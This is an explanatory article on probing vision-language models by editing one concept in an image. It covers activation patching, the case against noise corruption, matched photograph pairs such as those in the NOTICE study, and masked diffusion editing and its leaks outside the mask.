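# Semantic image editing as an intervention for probing multimodal models

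## Changing an image to find out how a model works

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text and either produces text or scores how well the image and text match. To learn what such a model relies on, researchers change one concept in an image (a colour, an object, the relation between two objects) and record how the model's answer or internal activity changes. The edit is "semantic" because it changes what the image shows, not merely its pixels. Most of these experiments use visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a question about an image.

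A researcher gives a VLM a photograph of a red car in a street and asks, "What colour is the car?" The model answers "red". The researcher then uses an image editor to turn the car green and repeats the question, and the model answers "green". This shows that the answer depends on some difference between the two images. If the paint is the only difference, the answer depends on the paint. But the editor may also have cast a green tint over the asphalt, replaced the car with another make, or blurred the houses behind it, and any of these changes could have caused the new answer.

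The strength of this evidence also depends on the question. If the researcher had asked "Is the car red?", a change from yes to no would be weaker evidence than the answer "green", because a no could have many other causes, such as an edit that mangled the car beyond recognition. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because either the edit failed or the model's answer never depended on the paint. If the vehicle is a fire engine, for example, the model may have learned from its training data that fire engines are red.

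The method described so far is behavioural probing, which compares the model's answers. It works even on a model that its owner offers only through a website. Internal probing compares what happens inside the network on the two images, so it requires access to the network's weights and intermediate values. It can show which parts of the model carry the difference between red and green, but the researcher has to know which parts of the model an image passes through.

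### How an image gets into a language model

A VLM's vision encoder cuts an image into square patches and computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Gemma 3 models that cut an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 4,096 patch embeddings. The models then average neighbouring embeddings to produce a 16 by 16 grid of 256 "visual tokens". Each token nominally covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, but the encoder mixes information between patches, so repainting a car door can also change the visual tokens over the sky.

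According to *LRCP* (2026), most current large VLMs then pass the visual tokens through a projector, a small network that converts each token into a vector the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model processes these vectors as if they were extra words in the prompt. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, used a single trained matrix as the projector: $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ is the projected tokens. Newer models are more elaborate. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer network that merges each 2-by-2 block of patch features into one token, and it also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

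In the alternative, cross-attention, extra layers let each text position draw information from the visual tokens, which never join the text. *Flamingo* (2022) placed such layers between the blocks of a frozen language model. *BLIP* (2022), whose model recurs throughout the work on image interventions, put one inside every block of its text encoder. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) points out that cross-attention keeps the image embeddings the same from layer to layer, which matters for anyone who wants to intervene, because a projection model updates them at every layer along with the words.

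In LLaVA, each visual token has its own internal state at every layer, which an experimenter can overwrite. BLIP's text encoder has only text positions to overwrite, and cross-attention has mixed the image into them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, compared five recent VLMs and had to write a separate adapter for each model family to run the same experiment on all of them.

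Inside the language model, each layer does two things to the state at each position. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write it as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP block. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of many small units, the attention heads, each with its own learned pattern of where to take information from. The MLP block works on one position at a time. In the car example, one might find a head that copies colour information from the visual tokens over the car to the end of the prompt, where the answer comes out, and an MLP block that turns this into a higher score for the word "green". Since both contributions are simply sums added to the running state, a researcher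 can take out one of them and put another in its place.

### Activation patching

That replacement is the basis of activation patching, the standard tool of internal probing. It descends from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for asking how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought the method to language models, with single neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. For the car it goes like this:

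1. The clean run. The researcher gives the model the red car and the question, and saves the internal activations.
2. The corrupted run. The model gets the green car and the same question. The researcher records the output.
3. The patched run. The model gets the green car again, but at one chosen place, say the output of head 7 in layer 15, the researcher overwrites the activation with the one from the clean run. Everything downstream then proceeds as normal.

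If the answer moves back towards "red", that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two images. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest to map which ones carry this information.

There are two usual ways to measure how far the answer moved. Let $r$ be the right answer for the clean image ("red") and $r'$ the right answer for the corrupted one ("green"). A logit is the raw score that the model assigns to a word before it converts scores into probabilities. The logit difference is

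$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r')$$

and the patching effect is the amount by which the patch raises it:

$$\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change in logit difference, $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}$, by $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}$, so that 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored everything. Suppose "red" leads "green" by 4 in the clean run, trails it by 3 in the corrupted run, and leads it by 0.5 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 3.5 of the 7 points lost, an effect of one half.

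The other measure, restoration probability, is the gain in the probability of the right answer:

$$P_{\text{patched}}(r) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)$$

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability for two reasons. First, a head that raises the score of every colour word equally doesn't help the model choose between red and green. Such a head leaves the logit difference unchanged but may change a probability. Second, probabilities can't fall below zero, which limits how much harm they can measure. In one of their experiments, the corrupted run gave the right answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no component, however harmful, could show an average effect below −0.03. The probability measure missed one harmful head that the logit difference detected.

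Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run finds components that are sufficient to restore an answer, while the reverse finds components that are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with two components that feed a third. If the model needs both, restoring one in the corrupted run does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one in the clean run breaks it. If either is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, and corrupting one does no harm because the other still works. Most of the VLM studies only patch clean activations into the corrupted run, so their maps may omit components that the model needs.

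A patch can also mislead even when the inputs are perfect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work in which a patch changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that had not been carrying the feature. As a control, the paper proposes comparing each effect with that of an arbitrary perturbation of the same size at the same place.

The most important limitation here is that patching only traces what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from the Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. Neither will find components that do the same thing in both runs. In the car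 example, patching will therefore leave out a head that only detects that there is a car, as intended. But if the green version also has a blurred background, and blur has some influence on the answer, the map will include components that process blur without distinguishing them from those that process colour.

### Noise, and the case against it

This requires a corrupted input, and the easiest way to make one is to add noise. Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation is "Seattle". To corrupt the input, they added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. Across 1,000 such facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at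 the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, carried this procedure over to BLIP, in what they describe as the first causal tracing tool for a VLM. The attraction of noise is easy to see. Swapping one word for another has no obvious counterpart in pixels, since it would take a second image aligned with the first, whereas noise will corrupt any photograph. They used colour questions from the dataset COCO-QA ("What is the color of the animal?"), the category on which BLIP did best, with 80% right. BLIP represents an image as 577 embeddings. Palit and colleagues multiplied each of them by random noise, then restored the states of the clean run one at a time and computed

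$$\Gamma = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(r) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)}{P_{\text{clean}}(r) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)}$$

which is the restoration probability as a share of what the noise had destroyed. Averaged over 200 questions, only the last of the twelve layers in BLIP's question encoder stood out, and only the last three in its answer decoder.

To explain this, they suggested that BLIP may process the image and question separately until the end, or that its final layers may override earlier ones that do contribute. Heimersheim and Nanda's principle points to another problem. Adding noise to all 577 embeddings removes the cow's colour along with the cow, the field and any sign that the input was a photograph. Because the clean and corrupted runs differ by the entire content of the image, comparing them can show where the model uses the image but reveals little about colour.

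Zhang and Nanda raised a separate objection, based on experiments with text alone. They ran the same patching experiments with noise and with a swapped word, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in", and got different results. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a sharp peak in the middle layers that was two to five times as high as the peak from word swaps. When GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the two methods identified different attention heads.

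Noise may push the model into states that never arise in training, and its attention patterns are consistent with this. On normal sentences, the attention heads that copy the right name to the output put 0.58 of their attention on that name. After a word swap, they behaved the same way, with the roles of the two names exchanged. Under noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring a group of upstream heads fully recovered the logit difference after a word swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). So noise removed the information and also seems to have disrupted the mechanism that would have used it.

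This is good evidence about one task in one small model. Zhang and Nanda call it tentative, say they are not claiming that the results from noise are illusory, and report some arithmetic tasks on which word swaps gave the sharper peaks. None of their models took images or had more than six billion parameters. The VLM literature has tended to cite the paper more confidently. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, for instance, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) write that it demonstrates that noise can lead to illusory results. The case against noise in images therefore began as an argument by analogy from language models, and not everybody has accepted it. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still corrupted all visual tokens with Gaussian noise strong enough to bring accuracy down to chance. The other objection, that noise over the whole image can't isolate a concept, applies to images directly.

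Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping words, or symmetric token replacement, instead of adding noise. They trace the method to the 2020 work on causal mediation and to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which mapped 26 attention heads involved in the John-and-Mary task. The replacement must be of the same kind and length as the original, so that the corrupted sentence could just as easily have appeared in the model's training data. This method became the template for work on images. As a visual equivalent, Golovanevsky and colleagues used pairs of photographs whose labels differ in one element, and others have used image editors.

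The text version works because swapping one word leaves every other word unchanged. A picture has no unit that can be swapped this way, so the analogy is limited. A car's redness covers thousands of pixels, and the same pixels also carry its shape, its shine and the reflection of the street.

### What a controlled intervention would be

In a controlled intervention on an image, the experimenter aims to change one property, object or relation, called the target concept, and keep everything else fixed. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025), which edits only a chosen region of each photograph, starts from the same ideal of altering the parts of the image that bear on the target concept and preserving the rest.

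Philosophers of causation arrived at a similar requirement in a different way. In a manipulability theory, "X causes Y" means roughly that one could change Y by manipulating X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes how the concept of an intervention replaced free human action, which older versions of the theory had relied on. James Woodward's 2003 version requires, among other things, that the manipulation affect Y only through X. An editor that blurs the street while turning the car green fails this requirement, because the blur could also change the model's answer.

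Researchers write interventions with the "do" operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses one notation for both halves of the work described here: $do(x = x')$ sets the input to a new value, and $do(a^{(l)} = a')$ sets an activation in layer $l$, which is what patching does. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) applies the operator to the concepts behind an image. For a classifier $f$ and a concept $C$ that is either present or absent, the effect of the concept is

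$$\mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

The subscript $g$ stands for the process that generates the images $I$ and is included because the measured effect depends on that process. The operator distinguishes this quantity from a plain comparison of pictures with and without the concept. Those pictures may differ in other ways too, because concepts such as cars and bicycles tend to appear in the same scenes.

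It helps to write out what an imperfect edit measures. Let $c$ be the target concept and $u$ everything else in the image, and let $f(c,u)$ be some number read off the model, such as the lead of "red" over "green". The edit was meant to change $c$ to $c'$. It also changed $u$ to $u'$. The observed effect is $f(c',u') - f(c,u)$, and it splits exactly into three parts:

- the concept's effect, $f(c',u) - f(c,u)$
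- the effect of the unintended changes, $f(c,u') - f(c,u)$
- the interaction, $f(c',u') - f(c',u) - f(c,u') + f(c,u)$

The interaction is the difference between the effect of making both changes together and the sum of their separate effects. Blurring the background might make no difference when the car is red but a large difference when it is an unusual shade of green. Liu and colleagues calculate a similar difference for components of a model, subtracting the summed effects of restoring each one alone from the effect of restoring them all together. In all five of their VLMs, the joint effect was smaller in magnitude than the summed effects. Their result concerns attention heads and MLP blocks rather than image edits, but it is a reason not to assume that effects inside these networks add up.

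Researchers want to measure the target concept's effect, but they can observe only the edit's total effect, which includes the effect of unintended changes. They can estimate the effect of those changes with a placebo edit, which sends the image through the same process but leaves the target concept as it was, for example by repainting a red car red. Suppose the model's score for "red" minus its score for "green" is 4 on the original, −3 on the green version and 2.5 on the repainted red one. The total effect is −7, and the unintended changes account for −1.5 of it. The remaining −5.5 combines the concept's effect with its interaction with the unintended changes, and this experiment cannot separate the two. The estimate also assumes that repainting in red disturbs the rest of the picture in the same way as repainting in green.

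If the editor makes random errors, such as darkening one street and brightening the next, their effects tend to cancel when averaged over hundreds of images. Errors that accompany the edit every time do not cancel, even in a large sample. If every car turned green also ends up with duller highlights, the average effect attributed to "green" includes the effect of the duller highlights. An average patching map combines the two effects in the same way.

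### Diffusion models

Most of the editors in this work are diffusion models, image generators that turn noise into an image in many small denoising steps. (This noise has nothing to do with the corruption described above. The generator has removed it before the picture reaches a VLM.)

Training starts from real images. The procedure mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion,

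$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step, when the image is almost intact, to nearly 0 at the last, when only noise remains. A network receives the mixture $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and learns to predict the noise in it. To generate an image one runs this backwards: start from pure noise, let the network predict the noise, subtract a little of it, and repeat, typically for a few dozen steps. The early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail.

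Text comes in as an additional input. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, and in many models the denoising network draws on them through cross-attention, much as BLIP's text encoder draws on an image. To make the result follow the prompt more closely, the generator usually makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt $y$ and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

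$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(x_t, y) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

The number $w$ is the guidance scale. At 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Higher values, often around 7, give images that match the text better but are less varied and sometimes have garish colours. An experimenter has no neutral value to choose, because the car may stay red if $w$ is low and the green may spread beyond the car if it is high.

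Generation starts from random noise, so the prompt "a green car in a street" produces a different car and street each time. An editing method therefore has to tie the output to the original photograph, and methods differ mainly in how they do this.

Running all these steps on full-size images takes a lot of computation, so Stable Diffusion, the open model behind many of the editing tools, works on a version compressed by an autoencoder. The autoencoder's first network, the encoder, turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each into a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell, which has 48 times fewer numbers. The model denoises this grid, and the autoencoder's second network, the decoder, then rebuilds the picture. The compression loses information, so small lettering, distant faces and fine textures change slightly even without an edit, anywhere in the picture, including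 parts unrelated to the car.

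## Matching real photographs that differ in one labelled concept

A researcher can avoid a diffusion model's errors by pairing real photographs. They look for a second photograph that shows a green car instead of editing the red car to make it green. Neither photograph contains a generator's artefacts. Both also resemble the photographs in a VLM's training data, which answers the objection that noise pushes a model into states it never reaches in training. Because people have already labelled large collections of photographs, the researcher can assemble hundreds of pairs from them.

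In their NOTICE study, Golovanevsky and colleagues call such a matched pair a semantic image pair. They retrieve pairs using only labels. In one of their datasets, every photograph is labelled with a subject, a verb and an object. For a photograph labelled (puppy, lying, grass), they look for another whose label shares two of the three entries, such as (goat, lying, grass). The puppy photograph serves as the clean image and the goat photograph as the corrupted one, and the model has to choose between the words "puppy" and "goat".

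### Earlier benchmarks of paired photographs

Researchers first paired pictures to detect models that answered questions without using the pictures. In the original VQA dataset, a model that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would have scored 87% on those questions. Pairing removes that advantage because the same question has a different answer for each picture, so a model that ignores the pictures must get at least one wrong.

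*Yin and Yang* (2015) used clipart scenes, which crowd workers rearranged until the answer to a question about the scene changed, and described getting such scenes in real images as nearly impossible. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, agreed that nobody could edit real photographs so finely, so they searched for existing ones. For each photograph, they found the 24 most similar images in the COCO collection, using the internal activations of an image classifier to measure similarity. Crowd workers then picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, contains about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

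For 22% of the questions, the workers could not find a suitable picture among the 24. Sometimes the object was so small that the similar images didn't contain it. In other cases the concept was too rare, as when workers had to find a banana that wasn't yellow. A larger collection would help with small objects, but rare combinations are a problem for any method that finds pictures instead of making them. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model might answer "yellow" without using the image. Testing for this requires an image of a banana of another colour, and photographs of those are scarce for the same reason.

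Later benchmarks paired photographs for other purposes. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models pay attention to word order. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as a tree in a shopping cart and a shopping cart in a tree. The benchmark controls only the text. Four expert annotators chose the photographs from Getty Images, and only 31 examples are tagged "Series", meaning that both photographs come from the same series and typically share people, background and lighting.

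*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) used model embeddings to find pairs of photographs. CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA and many other VLMs, gave both photographs in a pair nearly the same embedding (a cosine similarity above 0.95), although a second encoder, DINOv2, clearly separated them (below 0.6). The benchmark has 150 such pairs, with questions like whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the VLMs of the time got both questions right on fewer than a quarter of the pairs, which is worse than guessing. In a patching experiment, two photographs that plainly differ in the target concept can therefore still give almost the same clean and corrupted runs.

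### Three datasets with labels to match on

NOTICE takes its pairs from three existing datasets, and how good the pairs are depends on how people made the labels.

The puppy and the goat come from SVO-Probes. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) built this dataset in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* to test whether models understand verbs or rely on nouns. They extracted subject-verb-object triplets from the captions in a common training set and kept those they could pair with a triplet that had a different verb. They searched Google Images for each triplet and took five results. Three crowd workers then judged whether the subject, verb and object were all visible, and 58% of the images passed. Other workers wrote a sentence for each image, and a final round confirmed that the sentence did not fit the partner image.

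SVO-Probes contains over 48,000 pairs, each made up of an image and a sentence rather than two photographs. The pairs draw on about 14,000 images. In roughly 36,000 pairs the sentence does not match the image, and in 23,000 of those the mismatch is in the verb.

MIT-States has over 53,000 images of 245 kinds of objects in 115 states, such as melted butter or an ancient building. An early image search engine assigned the labels from the text around each picture, and nobody checked them by eye. In a test reported in *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* (2020), human raters chose the state that best described the object, and their choice matched the label only 32% of the time. The paper concludes that about 70% of the labels are noise. That estimate may be too high, since a building can be both ancient and huge, and raters had to rank one above the other. But allowing a second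 choice raised agreement with the labels only to 47%, and adding a random label would have raised it to 42%. *WARM-CAT* (2026) repeats the 70% estimate and offers a cleaned version of the dataset with about 14,000 images.

The third dataset, FER-2013, contains 35,887 faces in seven categories, from 8,989 happy ones to 547 disgusted ones. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how the dataset's makers searched Google for 184 emotion words such as "enraged", combined with words for gender, age and ethnicity. Software located the faces, and people threw out the images with wrong labels. The makers then cropped the remaining images, converted them to grey and shrank them to 48 by 48 pixels. Emotions are hard to read at this size. Human accuracy was about 65% in a small test by Goodfellow, and *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016) reports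 58.2%.

A wrong label makes a pair useless. If the "modern" building is as old as the "ancient" one, the two photographs differ only in things other than the target concept.

### What NOTICE did and found

Golovanevsky and colleagues turned the labels into questions with two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" For faces, the wrong option came from an opposing group of emotions. For MIT-States, it came from the same category as the right one (colour, shape or texture), and they used word embeddings to exclude near-synonyms. They put the questions to BLIP and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, with these results:

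| Dataset | What differs within a pair | BLIP, % correct | LLaVA, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | subject, verb or object | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| MIT-States | state of an object | 44.6 | 67.8 |
| FER-2013 | facial expression | 66.1 | 79.3 |

Guessing randomly between the two options would give 50% accuracy. BLIP could score so far below that on SVO-Probes because an answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly, including capitalization and verb form. The accuracies therefore depend on both visual recognition and answer formatting.

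For patching, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly and used 500 per task. The right option came before the "or" in half of them and after it in the other half, so a preference for one position could not explain the results. A filter like this is necessary because patching can't restore a right answer that the model never gave. But on SVO-Probes, it limits the findings about BLIP to the one question in six that the model answered correctly.

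The filter also lets lucky guesses through. Suppose BLIP recognised the expression on 32% of the faces and guessed between the two options on the rest. It would score 66%, close to its actual score, and about half of its right answers would be luck. When a model guesses, its answer doesn't depend on the face, so the pair can't be used to study how it reads faces. A better filter requires right answers on both images, which excludes a model that always favours the same word. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to questions about left and right, using pairs made of a photograph and its mirror image.

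Golovanevsky and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time and measured the change in logit difference. They did this for pairs of photographs and also for pairs of prompts, in which they replaced the two answer options with others of the same length. They called a head "universal" if its effect was consistently two standard deviations above the average, whatever the task and whichever input they had changed. In BLIP they named three cross-attention heads:

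- Head 0 in layer 3 performs what they call object detection. Attention from the answer word goes to the part of the image that shows the object or, on a face, to the mouth.
- Head 3 in layer 5 performs object suppression, directing attention away from the object. On faces it performs outlier suppression instead.
- Head 11 in layer 0 performs outlier suppression on all three datasets. The outliers are a few uninformative patches that attract very high attention in most heads. This head avoids them and spreads its attention evenly over the rest.

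Only the object detection head fits the definition of "universal". The object suppression head stood out when the photograph changed, but head 11 in layer 0 stood out only when the text changed, so the image pairs are evidence for two of the three heads.

LLaVA has no cross-attention, so they patched its self-attention heads. Patching at the answer word had almost no effect (at most 0.016 in logit difference), but at "Assistant:", the last part of the prompt, some heads reached 0.4. They report seven universal heads in one place and six in another, and find that all of them perform outlier suppression. They conclude from this that cross-attention ties words to image regions and that self-attention in LLaVA does not.

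The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Patching shows that a head matters, but the heads' functions were named by looking at attention maps, and Golovanevsky and colleagues grant that attention is a plausible but not necessarily faithful explanation of what a model does. The maps for LLaVA also cover the heads that mattered for both images and text. Another twelve heads had large effects only when the photograph changed, and a link between words and regions would be more natural to look for there.

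More recent patching on other models has found heads in the language model that handle a specific visual task. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports six heads in the VLM Ministral that rank among the ten strongest for every spatial axis it tested, and similar groups in Gemma and InternVL. It also calls these heads universal, but in a narrower sense, since all the questions they help answer are about direction.

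### What the labels leave free

All these results rest on the assumption that the pairs isolate the target concept. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the background can vary within a pair, but they argue that only the labelled content needs to be controlled because the image encoders in BLIP and LLaVA are robust to minor changes in an object's surroundings. They cite *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) in support.

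That paper gives the defence little support. Vilas and colleagues studied vision transformers, the kind of network that most VLMs use as an encoder, but only ones trained to classify images. They passed each image token through the model's final classification layer and counted how often the correct class ranked first. In one model, it ranked first for 71.9% of the tokens that covered the object, but for only 44.7% when they removed the background tokens from the input. When they removed the object tokens instead, the share of background tokens for which the correct class ranked first fell from 56.2% to 38.7%. They infer that the model's representation of a class includes the surroundings in which that class usually appears.

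Neither experiment replaced one background with another or involved a VLM, so they don't refute the claim that encoders are robust to a change of setting, but they are an odd citation for it.

The logit difference offers some protection, because a head that registers the weather affects it only if the weather changes how likely "puppy" is relative to "goat". Random differences between the photographs, like an editor's random errors, also tend to cancel over 500 pairs. Differences that correlate with the label are more worrying. Photographs of goats probably show more hillsides and fences, and photographs of puppies more lawns and living rooms. A head that responds to fences, and so makes "goat" more likely, would then look like a head that recognises goats.

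SVO-Probes leaves the most room for unlabelled differences between photographs. In one example, crowd workers confirmed that a puppy, lying down and grass were visible, but the pose, camera angle, distance, lighting, breed of dog and anything else in the picture could vary. The label "grass" also covers both a mown lawn and a mountain pasture. JPEG compression can matter too, since it noticeably changes CLIP's representation of a picture, according to Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* In MIT-States, photographs of an ancient building and a modern one show different buildings in different places, and the labels are less reliable than those in SVO-Probes.

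The faces are much better controlled. Cropping removes most of the scene, converting to grey removes colour, and all the images are the same tiny size. But the two faces usually belong to different people, and *Facial Expression Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the faces vary significantly in age and pose. The search terms included gender, age and ethnicity, but the labels record only the emotion, so a researcher can't use them to match an angry old man with a happy one.

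Researchers can tightly control real photographs by taking the pictures themselves. Kamath and colleagues put a camera on a tripod and took 205 sets of four pictures, in which the same two objects appear in different arrangements, for example a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. Position and lighting barely change within a set. A version of BLIP trained for VQA chose the right description for 47.8% of these pictures, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for people. This control limits variety, and the 820 photographs show only household objects and one dog against plain backgrounds. The method also works only for things that a person can rearrange by hand. To compare spatial relations with colours, Kamath and colleagues needed the same mug in red, yellow, green and blue, so they edited the photographs.

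## Editing only inside a mask

Recolouring a mug in a photograph leaves the table, light and camera angle unchanged. A second photograph from a web collection would almost never match the first in all these details. Local editing makes similarly isolated changes to other concepts. The researcher marks the region containing the target concept with a mask, which is a map of the pixels that may change. An image generator then redraws that region and leaves the rest of the photograph as it was.

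Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024), in *VisMin*, built a benchmark largely from such edits because they were dissatisfied with the paired photographs in Winoground and MMVP, the benchmark of 150 pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*. The two pictures in a pair can differ in objects, attributes and background at once, so one can't tell from a model's failure which difference it missed. The same problem arises in activation patching. If one replaces the puppy in NOTICE's example with a goat and leaves the lawn alone, a head that responds only to grass no longer appears in the map. This is a good argument for local editing, provided the edit really does leave the lawn unchanged.

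### How a masked edit works

Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski (2022), in *Blended Latent Diffusion*, described a recipe that needs no extra training, only an ordinary text-to-image diffusion model that works on compressed images. To turn the red car green:

1. The autoencoder compresses the photograph into its small grid of numbers, the latent. The program shrinks the mask to the same size, a factor of 8 in each direction, so that every cell of the grid is either open (1) or closed (0).
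2. The program adds noise to the latent, up to a level that the user chooses.
3. The diffusion model takes one denoising step on the entire grid, following the prompt "a green car".
4. The program goes back to the latent of the original photograph and adds the amount of noise that belongs to this stage.
5. It combines the two grids, taking the open cells from the new one and the closed cells from the original.
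6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until no noise is left, and the decoder turns the grid back into a picture.

Step 5 is the blending rule:

$$z_t = m \odot z_t^{\text{new}} + (1-m) \odot z_t^{\text{original}}$$

Here $m$ is the shrunken mask, $t$ is the stage of denoising, and $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. The model can match the new car to the street's light and perspective because its input includes the real street around the car at every stage. The blended grid may be inconsistent along the join, but the next denoising step smooths it out.

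The noise level in step 2 presents an awkward choice, because the early steps settle the rough colours as well as the layout, as Avrahami and colleagues found by decoding half-finished grids. If the edit starts from a little noise, the car keeps its shape but probably also its red. If it starts from a lot of noise, the model can make the car green but is also free to draw a different car. The mask protects the street. It does nothing for the wheels, the badge or the driver's face. (For colour alone, one can avoid this by shifting the hue of the masked pixels without any generator.)

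The rule is now widely used. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses it to keep the original background in altered images. *ReFlex* (2025) applies it in a newer type of generator, but only during the early steps. Other tools retrain the generator to edit inside a mask. The inpainting versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, receive the mask and the surrounding picture as extra inputs. The interpretability studies described below used models of this kind, which still work on the compressed grid and so have most of its problems.

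### What still changes outside the mask

Each cell of the grid covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the mask can't follow anything finer, such as a bicycle spoke or a mug's handle. With thin masks, the recipe often fails to make any visible change, because each blending step overwrites the little that the model has drawn. Avrahami and colleagues therefore start with a widened mask and shrink it as the steps proceed, which helps with smoke and clouds but less with the fine detail of a bracelet. *FlexEdit* (2024) also widens its masks, because very tight ones leave visible seams, but any widening lets the generator change a strip of the background.

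The autoencoder also loses detail outside the mask. In the examples of Avrahami and colleagues, the damage is visible in faces and in the lettering on book covers. If a researcher repaints a car in an image and asks a VLM to read a street sign before and after the edit, the sign may have changed.

A third leak arises because each cell affects pixels beyond its own patch of the image. Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, measured this spread in the autoencoder of FLUX.1, a newer image generator, by slightly changing a single cell and recording where the decoded picture changed. On images 256 pixels wide, half of the effect fell within about 16 pixels of the cell, and 90% within 105 pixels. In one of their examples, the background deteriorates far from the edited region. They grant that blending "worked *well enough*" in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, whose decoders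 spread each cell's effect less widely. VisMin and NOTICE used those earlier versions, so the leak in their images is probably smaller than in FLUX.1. Repeating the experiments with a newer and better-looking editor may produce a less stable background.

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *PixPerfect* that latent compression causes colour shifts, mismatched textures and visible seams, and that existing remedies usually fail to remove them completely. According to *Streamlining Image Editing with Layered Diffusion Brushes* (2025), unintended changes to the whole picture are especially troublesome when one edit follows another. An experimenter who wants the car in green, blue and yellow should therefore make each version from the original photograph, not the previous edit.

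Even a flawless masked edit preserves an object's shadow and reflection, because they lie outside its outline. A better autoencoder would not solve this. A dog's shadow on a sofa would stay the same, and a red car turned green would keep its red reflection on wet asphalt. A VLM might then infer the old colour from the reflection, or respond to the mismatch. Extending the mask over the reflection makes the picture consistent but lets the generator redraw more of the street. The medical-image editor RadEdit uses one mask for what must change and another for what must not, and leaves the rest free to adjust.

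Avrahami and colleagues acknowledge that GLIDE, an earlier editor from OpenAI, sometimes draws better shadows than their method. They also report that some of their results are only "piece-wise realistic", because they consider only the masked area when ranking candidate edits. Awal and colleagues avoid the problem earlier by telling the language model that screens their proposed edits to reject any that would require changes elsewhere in the picture. This is sensible, but it restricts the benchmark to concepts that have little effect on their surroundings.

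### Pasting the original pixels back

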